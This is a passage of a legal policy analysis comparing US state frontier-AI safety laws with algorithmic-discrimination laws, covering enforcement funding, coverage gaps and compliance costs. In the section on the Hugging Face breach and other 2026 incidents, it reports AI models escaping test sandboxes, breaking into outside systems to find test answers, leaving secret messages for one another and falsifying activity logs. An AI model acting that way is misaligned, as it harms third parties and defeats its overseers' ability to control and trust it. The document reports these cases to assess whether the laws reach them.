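The 2024 figures come from Rice and colleagues, who found that rules on consequential decisions were the most common approach in state AI bills that year. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first frontier bill at either state or federal level, so there were none in 2023.

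Frontier bills were too few to have used much legislative time, although the table at first seems to fit the crowding-out argument. Discrimination was the leading subject in 2024, and by 2026 frontier laws were passing while Colorado's act had shrunk. But in 2025 there were about four bills on automated decisions for every frontier bill, and 19 of the automated-decision bills never moved past introduction. Those bills had enough sponsors but too little support, which frontier bills could have caused only by using up political capital.

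Other subjects took up far more of legislators' time in 2026. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws enacted by July 1. Lawmakers had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and enacted 14. They had enacted 28 laws on data centers and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. According to Inside Privacy's *State Lawmakers Introduce New Wave of Personalized Algorithmic Pricing Bills* (2026), legislators in at least 24 states had introduced more than 40 bills on companies that use personal data to set individual prices. Babwah Brennen described a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in the same months, but found that frontier regulation was advancing only slowly. Chatbots and data centers are therefore more likely than frontier models to be competing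 with algorithmic discrimination for legislators' time.

Babwah Brennen offers a partial explanation for that shift. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws named child safety and data center infrastructure among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. A legislator who feared losing federal broadband money had a reason to choose those subjects over hiring bias and frontier safety. Babwah Brennen cautions that chatbots and data centers would probably have drawn a lot of attention anyway.

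State legislatures may be starting to have less time for AI bills. In 2025, states had enacted 121 AI laws by July 1, compared with 109 by the same date in 2026, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. If the decline continues, new subjects may displace old ones more often than they did while the total was growing.

The decline in discrimination law is also easy to overstate. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that new state laws impose affirmative duties against discrimination. Both accounts can be right, because Babwah Brennen was writing about broad protection that covers hiring, lending and housing together. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) that states have been replacing general laws with narrower ones on many AI subjects.

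### Both subjects in the same session

National totals cannot show whether the same lawmakers chose one subject over the other. Sessions in which both came up are more informative.

| State and year | Automated decisions | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | AB 2930 did not pass | SB 1047 passed; governor vetoed it |
| California, 2025 | SB 7 passed, governor vetoed it; AB 1018 and SB 420 passed one chamber | Governor signed SB 53 |
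| California, 2026 | Law on employers that let AI alone decide a firing | SB 53 already in force |
| New York, 2025 | S 1169 passed the Senate only | Governor signed the RAISE Act |
| New York, 2026 | Senate passed S 1169 again | Legislature amended the RAISE Act |
| Illinois, 2026 | HB 3773, from 2024, took effect | Governor signed SB 315 |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Employment rules in SB 5 | Whistleblower rules in SB 5 |
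| Virginia, 2025 | HB 2094 passed; governor vetoed it | No law |
| Colorado, 2026 | Legislature replaced its 2024 act | No law |

California's 2024 session is the best single case for the view that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out work on algorithmic discrimination. The legislature passed SB 1047 after a national argument about catastrophic risk, while AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions, failed. However, AB 331, a similar bill by the same author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had also failed in 2023, when California lawmakers had no frontier bill to consider.

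Gluck, Do and Rice's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* classed eight of the bills that reached Governor Newsom in 2025 as affecting industry. He signed SB 53 in September and vetoed SB 7 in October. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems, limited what employers could use the systems for, and let affected workers see their data. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the notice requirements were unfocused and would cover even harmless tools.

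Newsom's record that autumn does not fit well with the idea that a governor has only enough goodwill with business to sign one AI law a year, because he signed a law on companion chatbots as well as SB 53. SB 53 also used little of that goodwill, since it bound a handful of developers, while SB 7 would have applied to employers throughout the state. Newsom did not have to give up SB 7 to sign SB 53, and SB 7 would have faced the same opposition without SB 53.

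Bauer-Kahan's other bills suggest that algorithmic discrimination may also compete with child safety for legislators' attention. In 2025 she carried AB 1018, which would have required third-party audits of tools used in consequential decisions, and AB 1064, on companion chatbots for children. AB 1064 reached the governor, but AB 1018 passed only one chamber. A sponsor with two major bills in the same weeks may have to choose which to fight for, though AB 1018 was also broader and would have affected more businesses, which could also explain why it stalled.

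The following year Newsom signed the law on AI and firing. It is much narrower than SB 7, but it shows that the state had not lost interest in automated decisions after passing a frontier law, contrary to what single-action bias would predict.

In 2025, both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier law, but only the Senate passed S 1169, a discrimination bill sponsored by Senator Kristen Gonzalez. S 1169 would ban high-risk AI systems that produce algorithmic discrimination or have not passed an independent audit. The Senate passed it again in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. The RAISE Act was already law, but Engine considered New York the state that had pushed the broad model hardest that session.

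Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, was also sponsoring bills on training data and on strict liability for AI developers. If the RAISE Act took his time and influence from other bills, it was probably from those. S 1169 had its own sponsor and needed a vote in the Assembly, which had already taken up the RAISE Act. It twice failed to pass there, which is at least consistent with the RAISE Act crowding it out. But S 1169 is closer to Colorado's 2024 act than to any state law now in force, and similar bills were failing across the country.

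Illinois is a clear example of legislators handling both kinds of risk. But it is a weak test of whether the two compete for attention within a single session, because HB 3773 passed long before lawmakers took up SB 315.

Connecticut is the only one of these states that put both subjects in one bill, so it is the nearest test of the third premise. Its legislature had twice failed to pass a broad law on high-risk decisions. One version, SB 2, did not become law even after the Senate reduced it mostly to transparency rules in 2025. SB 5 passed in 2026 with binding rules on employment decisions, but its only frontier provision was whistleblower protection. The law therefore created more duties on discrimination than on frontier safety, the reverse of what people who worry about crowding out usually expect.

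Virginia's HB 2094 and Colorado's act were both discrimination measures with no frontier law alongside them, and they fared no better than the bills in California and New York. A handful of sessions is too few to settle whether one kind of risk displaces the other. Bill trackers also wouldn't show the effect if an advocacy group assigned its staff to frontier safety and therefore never drafted a discrimination bill.

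### Why Colorado's duties shrank

Discrimination law lost the most in Colorado, which makes the state the most important case for the argument, but no frontier law was competing there. Colorado lawmakers have introduced more than 108 AI-related bills since 2021 and passed thirteen core AI laws, according to CAID (2026). LexBlog (2026) reported three other AI bills from the end of the 2026 session, one on chatbots and two on health care. A separate bill on AI whistleblowers touched on frontier concerns, but it was minor compared with the fight over the 2024 act.

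The legislature did not run short of time for the AI act, since it returned to it in three sessions. The governor called the August 2025 special session mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, so if anything took time away from a compromise on the act that month, it was the budget.

Industry opposition explains much more. Gluck, Do and Rice reported that business and free-market advocates across the country attacked broad laws like Colorado's as a threat to innovation and American competitiveness, and that lawmakers in several states removed governance duties from bills to get them passed. In Colorado, the governor shared some of these objections from the day he signed the act, and the duties removed in 2026 were the ones that cost companies the most.

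Litigation explains the timing of the replacement law better than its content. The replacement came days after the court order against enforcement, but legislators had been trying to narrow the act before xAI sued. The lawsuit gave the act's supporters a reason to accept terms they had earlier refused.

In the same years, lawmakers in California and New York gave up the strictest frontier duties they had first proposed. If frontier safety had been taking political support away from discrimination law, frontier duties should have grown, or at least held steady, as Colorado's discrimination duties shrank. Instead, legislators in all three states moved from duties to prevent harm toward duties to disclose information. That points to a common cause, probably resistance from companies and governors to binding standards, along with federal pressure on the states.

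### The EU's postponement

The European Union's AI Act provides a test of the opposite arrangement, in which one law covers both kinds of risk. Its chapter on high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers amended the Act that summer and moved the date to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

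They did not change the schedule for general-purpose models. Providers of these models had been subject to duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The rules most relevant to discrimination would also have been in force that day, but they now come sixteen months later.

Supporters of separate statutes could say that they predicted this. The Act covered both subjects, and the duties on discrimination were postponed. At a minimum, the postponement shows that putting two sets of duties in one law does not guarantee that they stay on the same schedule.

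But the high-risk chapter could be postponed without the model rules gaining anything. The Commission did not bring the model rules forward, and the EU could have enforced both chapters on the original date if it had been ready. It was not ready to enforce the high-risk chapter because the European standards bodies were late with the detailed technical standards that companies were to rely on, and several member states had not appointed authorities to enforce the chapter. Businesses, including many ordinary users of AI as well as technology companies, also lobbied for a delay.

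The model chapter needed much less preparation. The Code of Practice for model developers was finished in July 2025, and the AI Office already existed. It had at most a few dozen companies to supervise, rather than employers and banks across 27 countries.

The two kinds of risk could still compete for staff time. The Commission had to produce guidance on high-risk systems while its AI Office was also overseeing the Code, and it missed its February 2026 deadline. Work on models may have delayed work on high-risk systems, but confirming this would require knowing how the Commission assigned its staff. Late standards would have forced a postponement in any case.

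Colorado and the EU both delayed their duties on algorithmic discrimination, although Colorado's law covered only discrimination and the EU's also covered catastrophic risk. Both sets of duties applied to a large and varied group of companies and required them to assess their own systems before there was an agreed way to do it. Those features explain the delays better than whether a law also covers catastrophic risk. Colorado later abolished most of its duties while the EU kept its own, but that may only reflect how much harder it is to repeal a law that 27 governments negotiated.

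### Enforcement money and staff

The offices that enforce the two kinds of law have very different sources of money.

| State | Office for frontier reports | Its funding | Office for automated decisions | Its funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | No fee in SB 53 | Civil rights and privacy agencies | State budget; the privacy agency has a guaranteed yearly sum |
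| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Fees from large developers | New York City's consumer and worker protection department | City budget |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Fees from large developers | Department of Human Rights | State budget |
| Colorado | None | None | Attorney general | $46,190 and 0.4 of a position for 2026–27 |

New York and Illinois make the companies they regulate pay for frontier AI oversight. A legislator in either state who wants more staff for frontier reports doesn't have to take money from civil rights enforcement, and cutting the frontier office would not free any money for hiring audits. The first two premises of the argument are therefore false in those states.

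In California, by contrast, SB 53 charges no fee, so the Office of Emergency Services must handle incident reports alongside its work on earthquakes and wildfires. The state's privacy agency, which wrote the rules on automated decisions, has guaranteed funding of $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, which voters approved when they created it in 2020. That money has to cover all of the agency's privacy work, but regulation of automated decisions still has more secure funding than the frontier program in the state that passed the first frontier law.

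Colorado's attorney general has very little money to police employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and schools, even though Colorado has no frontier law. The New York State comptroller's audit showed that New York City's department was also weak on enforcement before the state had a frontier law. Legislators and city officials underfunded enforcement against biased tools even when no frontier law was competing for their attention.

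Lawyers are harder to separate than budgets, because one attorney general may enforce both kinds of law, as in Connecticut. If an attorney general has six lawyers who understand software, and a frontier developer's challenge to a penalty occupies three of them for two years, only three are left to investigate hiring tools during that time. Having two statutes instead of one would not prevent this, since the same lawyers would handle both.

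Fees could solve part of the problem for discrimination law too. If Colorado charged 5,000 deployers $100 a year each, it would raise $500,000 a year, more than ten times what the legislature provided. But fees on frontier AI are easy to impose because only a few large companies pay them. A fee on every employer that buys resume software would meet the same opposition that defeated the impact assessments.

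## Harms that neither kind of law reaches

Critics of separate statutes say that separation leaves some harms covered by neither law. A gap can be attributed to separation only if a common framework would plausibly have covered the harm. Lawmakers also leave harms out by setting a high threshold or wording a clause badly, and they could do either in a merged law.

A gap comes from having separate laws if it would close when a legislature merged the two statutes and kept every number and exception. If the frontier law counts only events with more than 50 victims, the merged law would still miss an accident with 40, so the threshold causes that gap. In another case, the frontier law might make a company assess its model for weapons risks but not for bias, while the discrimination law doesn't apply to the company at all. Lawmakers writing a single list of risks to assess would probably have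 included bias, so separation causes that gap. The test always involves a guess about what lawmakers would have written. Texas put several harms under common definitions and still left out unintended bias and unintended catastrophes.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was internally testing the models' hacking ability with its usual safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its testing days later.

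SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The breach resembled three of the four kinds of event that developers must report, but for each kind, at least one required element was missing or open to dispute.

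| Event a developer must report under SB 53 | Present in the breach | Missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Nothing reported | Both elements |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | A cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
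| Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | Secret messages and falsified logs | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A loss of control is reportable if it causes even one bodily injury. Financial harm counts only at the level of a catastrophe, so a developer that lost control of a model might not have to report the incident to the state if the model did $900 million in damage but hurt no one.

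The rule on deception is harder to apply. The AI research nonprofit METR, which investigated the breach, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the rule on deception has an exclusion for tests, and it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not the models' deception of OpenAI. The other three rules have no exception for tests, so if the escaped models had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it even though they were under evaluation.

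The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act does not explain how to judge that. Agents that coordinate a break-in and conceal it look more dangerous than their developer had assumed. OpenAI could reply that searching for test answers is very different from killing 50 people. The developer makes this judgment first, and nobody in state government checks it unless the company reports the incident or someone else complains.

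Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its evidence of deception in late August. His office did not change its position afterward. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

SB 53 could still apply to the breach if OpenAI broke its own published framework, which must cover models that evade oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation, could then seek a penalty.

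A duty to report would not have revealed the breach much sooner, because both companies disclosed it in July. The state would also have learned little from the report, since SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, provided a fuller account, but they could investigate only on OpenAI's terms. They examined the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked. A mandatory audit, unlike an incident report, might have filled some of these gaps.

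### How Sacramento responded

In July, Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. By September he was telling Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach because it had several triggers. He is probably right, because the final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if no one had been hurt.

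Governor Newsom's office did not accept that the veto had been a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, pointed to his signature on SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of only part of the act. Each year the Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The act also authorizes the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations on accepting federal reporting rules, but these would not widen the definition, so legislators would have to do that themselves.

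Wiener's comparison also shows that separation did not cause this gap, because SB 1047 was a stand-alone frontier bill that did not address discrimination. Lawmakers knew that SB 53 did less, since an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". A law that merged SB 53 with one like Colorado's and kept both sets of definitions would still not have covered the breach, because no one made a decision about an individual. The EU's wider definition of a serious incident might have covered it, but only because the EU set no minimum level of harm, and a separate frontier law could do the same.

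### Other incidents in 2026

Mission Local reported that several more cases fell outside SB 53. Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to the live systems of outside organizations, including three organizations in Anthropic's case. Reuters linked OpenAI to autonomous agents that had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI also said in July that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

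In an April incident, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went beyond the request by getting onto the wider internet. SB 53's exclusion for tests fits this case better than the Hugging Face breach, since the researcher had asked for an escape. But the exclusion concerns deception, and a model can escape without deceiving anyone.

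The German case is the best evidence that a wider reporting duty would matter. The victim of the Hugging Face breach noticed it and spoke up within days, but the public learned of OpenAI's link to the German website only in September, about four months after the event, from journalists. No one can say how many similar events developers have kept to themselves. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

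The state's first yearly report only has to cover critical safety incidents and could leave out all of these cases, so it will not settle the question.

New York's RAISE Act would not have changed the result, because it takes effect only in January 2027. A similar breach after that date would also go unreported there, because New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that amended the act, repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

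### Attempts to widen the frontier laws

On August 22, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face breach and does not require an injury or a billion dollars in damage. But the quoted passage concerns monitoring, and a company could monitor its models diligently without telling the state what it found.

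Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* calls OpenAI's new position on SB 53 a change of emphasis, which fits the record better than the reversal presented in some other coverage. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, and Engadget dated the opposition to 2024. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, and SB 53 did not exist until January 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, but the letter did not name SB 53, according to Diario TI.

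None of the three states appears to have amended its frontier law in response to the incidents. New York finished its amendments in March and Illinois enacted its law on July 6, both before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. California's legislature was still meeting at that point, but its regular session closed on August 31, nine days after OpenAI's request. New York's new oversight office must include any recommended changes to the RAISE Act in its yearly reports, the first of which is due in 2028.

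### Four test cases

The incidents of 2026 mostly test the frontier laws, but the four hypothetical cases below also test Colorado's 2026 act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because the definitions that decide these cases are the same in both.

| Case | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Colorado's 2026 act | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer uses a chatbot to rank applicants, against the provider's policy | No catastrophic risk (California § 22757.11(c); New York § 1420(3)) | Exclusion for chat tools may apply (§ 6-1-1701(2)(b)(III)) | Drafting |
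| A frontier model gives biased answers outside any covered decision | No catastrophic risk | No consequential decision (§ 6-1-1701(3)) | Separation |
| An AI-caused accident kills 30 people | Reportable only as a loss of control (§ 22757.11(d)(3); § 1420(4)(c)) | No consequential decision | Drafting |
| A small developer releases a dangerous model | Below the compute threshold (§ 22757.11(i); § 1420(9)) | No consequential decision | Threshold |

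### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a recruiter at a Denver company pastes 80 resumes into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. The provider's usage policy forbids this, but she has not read it. She interviews those ten and rejects the rest.

Colorado's law excludes a chat tool from its definition of ADMT if the tool is subject to a policy that prohibits using its output in consequential decisions, and if it was not sold, promoted, set up or "intended by a person" for use in those decisions. The chatbot here meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whose intention counts, because the recruiter intended it to rank applicants but the provider did not.

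Lawyers have summarized the exclusion differently. A National Law Review article says it depends on the intended use and the provider's policy, which suggests that the act does not cover the employer. A Mondaq article says it applies only if no one uses the tool to make a consequential decision about an individual. Under that reading, the act would cover the employer.

The wording gives some support to both readings. Where lawmakers wanted only the developer's intention to count, as in the rules on a developer's liability, they wrote "by the developer". Here they wrote "by a person", which could include a recruiter. But if any user's intention defeated the exclusion, it would protect only chatbots that no one was using for these decisions, and the act's duties do not apply to those anyway. Courts usually avoid readings that make a clause redundant. Unless the attorney general's rules settle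 the question, courts will have to decide it.

If the exclusion applies, the rejected applicants get no notice, no chance to correct their data and no right to human review. An employer that bought a purpose-built screening tool would owe them all three, so under the act a company would have fewer duties if it used a product in a way the maker had forbidden. Whether or not the exclusion applies, the provider owes the employer no documentation, because developers must supply it only for tools sold or configured for consequential decisions.

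The frontier laws add almost no protection. If the chatbot runs on a frontier model, the developer's transparency report must list any general restrictions on the model's use, which might include the ban on hiring decisions. Neither law requires the developer to enforce the ban.

This gap comes from how Colorado drafted its law. Illinois's HB 3773 covers employers' use of generative AI and has no similar exclusion, so a stand-alone discrimination law can reach the recruiter.

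### Biased answers outside any covered decision

Suppose women and men with the same experience ask a widely used frontier model what salary to request, and the model suggests lower figures to the women. No employer has used an automated tool on them, and each woman decides for herself what to ask for.

Colorado's act covers decisions made about a person, such as a rejection or a pay offer, but the model has only given advice. The exclusion for chat tools very likely applies, because the provider has a usage policy and no one intends the tool to decide anything. The act's clause on dividing liability does not apply either, since it requires a discrimination claim arising from a consequential decision.

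The frontier laws apply to the developer but do not cover this harm. Suppose biased advice leads a million women to each accept $2,000 a year less than they otherwise would have received. Their combined loss is $2 billion a year, twice the laws' $1 billion threshold for property damage, but it does not come from a single incident, and biased advice is not among the listed ways a model can cause a catastrophe. Neither law requires the developer to test for bias or publish the results. The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's own safety framework, so a developer could falsely claim to have removed gender bias without breaking either law.

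The separation of the two kinds of law explains this case better than the other three. The frontier laws already require the right company, the model's developer, to assess the model, publish the results and describe them truthfully. But California limited these duties to catastrophic risks, and Colorado limited its protection against bias to decisions. NIST's profile for generative AI lists both harmful bias and weapons information as risks, so a state that based a single law on that profile would probably have required developers to assess both.

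The EU's example gives reason to doubt that merging the two kinds of law would close the gap, since its Code of Practice does not always require developers to assess discrimination. Lawmakers could also close the gap without a merger by adding bias to the topics frontier developers must assess.

### An accident that kills 30 people

Suppose a company lets a frontier model run the valves at a gas terminal overnight. The model misreads a sensor and causes an explosion that kills 30 workers.

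The list of causes is a bigger obstacle than the requirement of more than 50 victims, which counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it. The model did not help anyone make a weapon or evade anyone's control. It also did not carry out a cyberattack or do anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, because those crimes require intent and this was a mistake. By the wording of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a malfunction like this is not a catastrophic risk even if it kills 500 people. California's legislature seems to have intended a wider definition, since its findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

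The developer might still have to report the accident as a loss of control, for which a single injury is enough. Neither act defines loss of control. The reporting rule would probably apply if the night supervisor ordered the model to stop and it carried on. But if the model followed its instructions and misjudged the pressure, the developer could argue that no one had lost control of it. Two explosions with the same death toll could therefore have different legal results.

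Colorado's act does not apply because the model made no decision about any of the workers. The act could apply if 30 patients died one by one after software wrongly rated them a low priority for treatment, but it exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy law from most of its duties.

A merged law would not cover the explosion either if it kept the same list of causes. Lawmakers could cover it in a separate frontier law by adding serious malfunctions to the list.

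### A small developer's dangerous model

Suppose a start-up with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model turns out to give expert help with a biological weapon. The frontier laws describe this kind of harm, but the start-up used only 40 percent of the computing power that would make it a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to write a safety plan or report an incident, even if the model has caused deaths.

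The start-up could also download a larger company's open model, which anyone can modify, and fine-tune it cheaply. The laws count the original training run toward a model's total computing power, so the result might pass the threshold and be a frontier model. But the start-up would not be a frontier developer, because it has not used, and does not intend to use, that much computing power to train the model. Wiener pointed to a related limit when he told Mission Local that countless open models are already free to download and that developers overseas built many of them.

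SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models. Its whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model. A safety engineer at a large laboratory could therefore be protected when she warns the attorney general about a small model, even though her employer has no duty to report the same danger.

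Whether Colorado's act applies to the start-up depends on its product, not its size. If the start-up sold its model to landlords for scoring tenants, it would have to give them documentation. But the act would impose no duties on it for a model that helps with weapons.

The compute threshold causes this gap, and Governor Newsom criticized a similar weakness when he vetoed SB 1047. A merged law would also need a way to exclude harmless models. A state could adopt the EU's lower threshold and its power to designate smaller models in a separate frontier law.

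### What other laws already cover

Defenders of separate statutes can answer that the two kinds of law were not meant to cover every harm. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, noted that states were also considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself has not made a biased decision or caused a catastrophe, so neither kind of law would help him. States responded by enacting 14 chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Many states also have laws on sexual or political deepfakes. Lawmakers have been able to pass narrow statutes quickly for harms with identifiable victims and a recognizable product.

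That approach depends on someone noticing the harm first. None of those laws would help the people in the four cases, and only some of those people could rely on older law.

An employer that relied on a biased chatbot to reject the job applicants can still be liable under civil rights law, even if the chatbot doesn't count as ADMT. But an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

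Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, is the main recourse for families after the explosion. Thirty deaths would attract capable lawyers, and neither frontier law takes away existing claims. But the RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, and courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product under product liability law. The government would also learn of the accident, because employers must report a worker's death to the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours, compared with 15 days for an AI incident in California. But the terminal's operator would file that report and may not know why the model failed.

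Lawsuits are much less useful against the start-up. If its model contributed to $2 billion in harm and it had $20 million in assets and insurance, victims could recover at most one cent on the dollar from it. The prospect of paying $20 million is a weak reason to prevent $2 billion in damage, so a legal duty that applies before release matters more for small developers than for rich ones.

Computer crime law offered a possible remedy for the Hugging Face breach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That statute covers people who intentionally gain access without permission, but OpenAI's staff had not told the models to attack another company. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but a lawsuit wouldn't require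 either company to warn the public about the next model.

The women who received lower salary suggestions have the weakest claims under other laws. Employment discrimination law binds employers, and the model's developer was not acting as one. Consumer protection law might help if the developer had advertised the model as unbiased. Otherwise each woman would have to prove what salary the model would have suggested to a man and what she would have earned if she had asked for more.

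## Overlapping duties and compliance cost

Critics who find gaps between the two kinds of state law also say that the laws make companies duplicate work. Several states may impose the same duty, so a developer has to report one incident to each of them. A company that trains a powerful model and also sells hiring software may be subject to both a frontier law and a discrimination law.

Complying with similar laws in several states is a larger burden than complying with both of one state's laws. Any employer that recruits nationally faces the first burden, whereas only a handful of developers train frontier models, and fewer still also sell tools for decisions about people. Merging a state's two laws would not reduce the burden of complying with other states' laws. That burden is heavier in hiring than in frontier safety because hiring rules differ from state to state, while lawmakers mostly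 copied the frontier laws from one another.

### One incident, four reports

Suppose a frontier model runs the robots in an Ohio warehouse. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a supervisor orders the model to stop, but it keeps going and a robot breaks a worker's wrist. The developer learns of this within the hour and shuts the model down. A loss of control that injures someone is a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois. The accident happened in Ohio, but the reporting rules in California and New York don't depend on where an incident occurs. The New York act applies if the model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, as any widely sold model would be.

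The developer would have until Thursday morning to report to New York's new office and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It would have until March 16 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Because the developer has stopped the model and no one else is in danger, the 24-hour rule for imminent risks probably does not apply.

All four reports would give the same brief account of what happened and why it qualifies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the four items listed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Illinois requires them too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer could write one page, send it to all four offices on Thursday, and file an amended report in California and New York if it learned more.

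If the investigation and first report took 100 staff hours, three extra filings at two hours each would add six hours. The costs that don't overlap are probably larger. Large developers must file ownership statements in New York and Illinois on different schedules and pay fees in both, and Illinois can charge $1,000 a day for operating without a statement. The Illinois audit, which no other state requires, is likely to cost far more than any of this.

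### One applicant, four sets of rules

Suppose a national employer advertises a remote job in 2027 and receives 1,000 applications. Its software ranks them, and recruiters read only the top 50. If an applicant is ranked 400th and rejected, the employer's duties to her depend on where she lives.

| | Denver | Chicago | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice, which can be a prominent posting | Notice that the employer uses AI | Notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Notice ten business days ahead |
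| Testing for bias | None required | None required | None required, but testing counts in a lawsuit | Yearly independent audit with a published summary |
| After the rejection | Description within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable | Nothing specific to AI | Information about the decision if she asks | Nothing specific to AI |
| If the tool is biased | She can sue under older discrimination law | She can bring a charge under the AI amendment | She can sue under discrimination law, which the state's regulations apply to such tools | The audit law does not forbid its use |

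California's privacy rules and New York City's law probably apply because no one read her application, so the software in effect made the decision. If a recruiter had seriously considered every applicant, those two might not apply, but the employer would still have to follow Colorado's rules if the ranking materially influenced the result. The employer therefore has to decide separately for each place whether the tool is covered. A frontier developer doesn't have this problem because the three frontier laws use nearly the same definitions.

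The employer can still combine some of the work. It could send every applicant one notice, ten business days ahead, with everything the four places require. National Law Review notes that Colorado requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after a decision. California's employment regulations require four years, so keeping records that long would satisfy both. The employer could also use a New York City audit as some evidence of anti-bias testing in a California lawsuit, though the audit doesn't cover age or disability.

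The steps after a rejection are harder to combine. The employer could offer Colorado's explanation and human review to everyone, but it would then review rejections in places where no law requires it. Or it could sort applicants by address and run several procedures. Either choice costs money. Colorado's 2026 act has no exemption for small employers, so a company with 20 employees faces the same choice as one with 20,000 if both recruit in the same places.

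### A developer that also sells hiring software

A developer would be subject to both kinds of law if, for example, it had more than $500 million in revenue, had trained a frontier model, sold a resume-scoring product built on that model, and used the product to hire its own staff. By 2028, when Illinois's framework and audit duties apply, it would have at least twelve sets of documents, notices and reports to manage.

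| Item | Where required | Reusable for the other subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | California, New York, Illinois | Slightly: the part on internal governance |
| Transparency report for each model | California, New York, Illinois | Partly: intended uses and restrictions |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | No |
| Critical safety incident reports | California, New York, Illinois | No |
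| Ownership disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | No |
| Independent audit of compliance | Illinois | No |
| Anonymous channel for staff reports | California, Illinois, Connecticut | Yes, if it also accepts reports of bias |
| Documentation for buyers of the hiring product | Colorado | Partly: from the transparency report |
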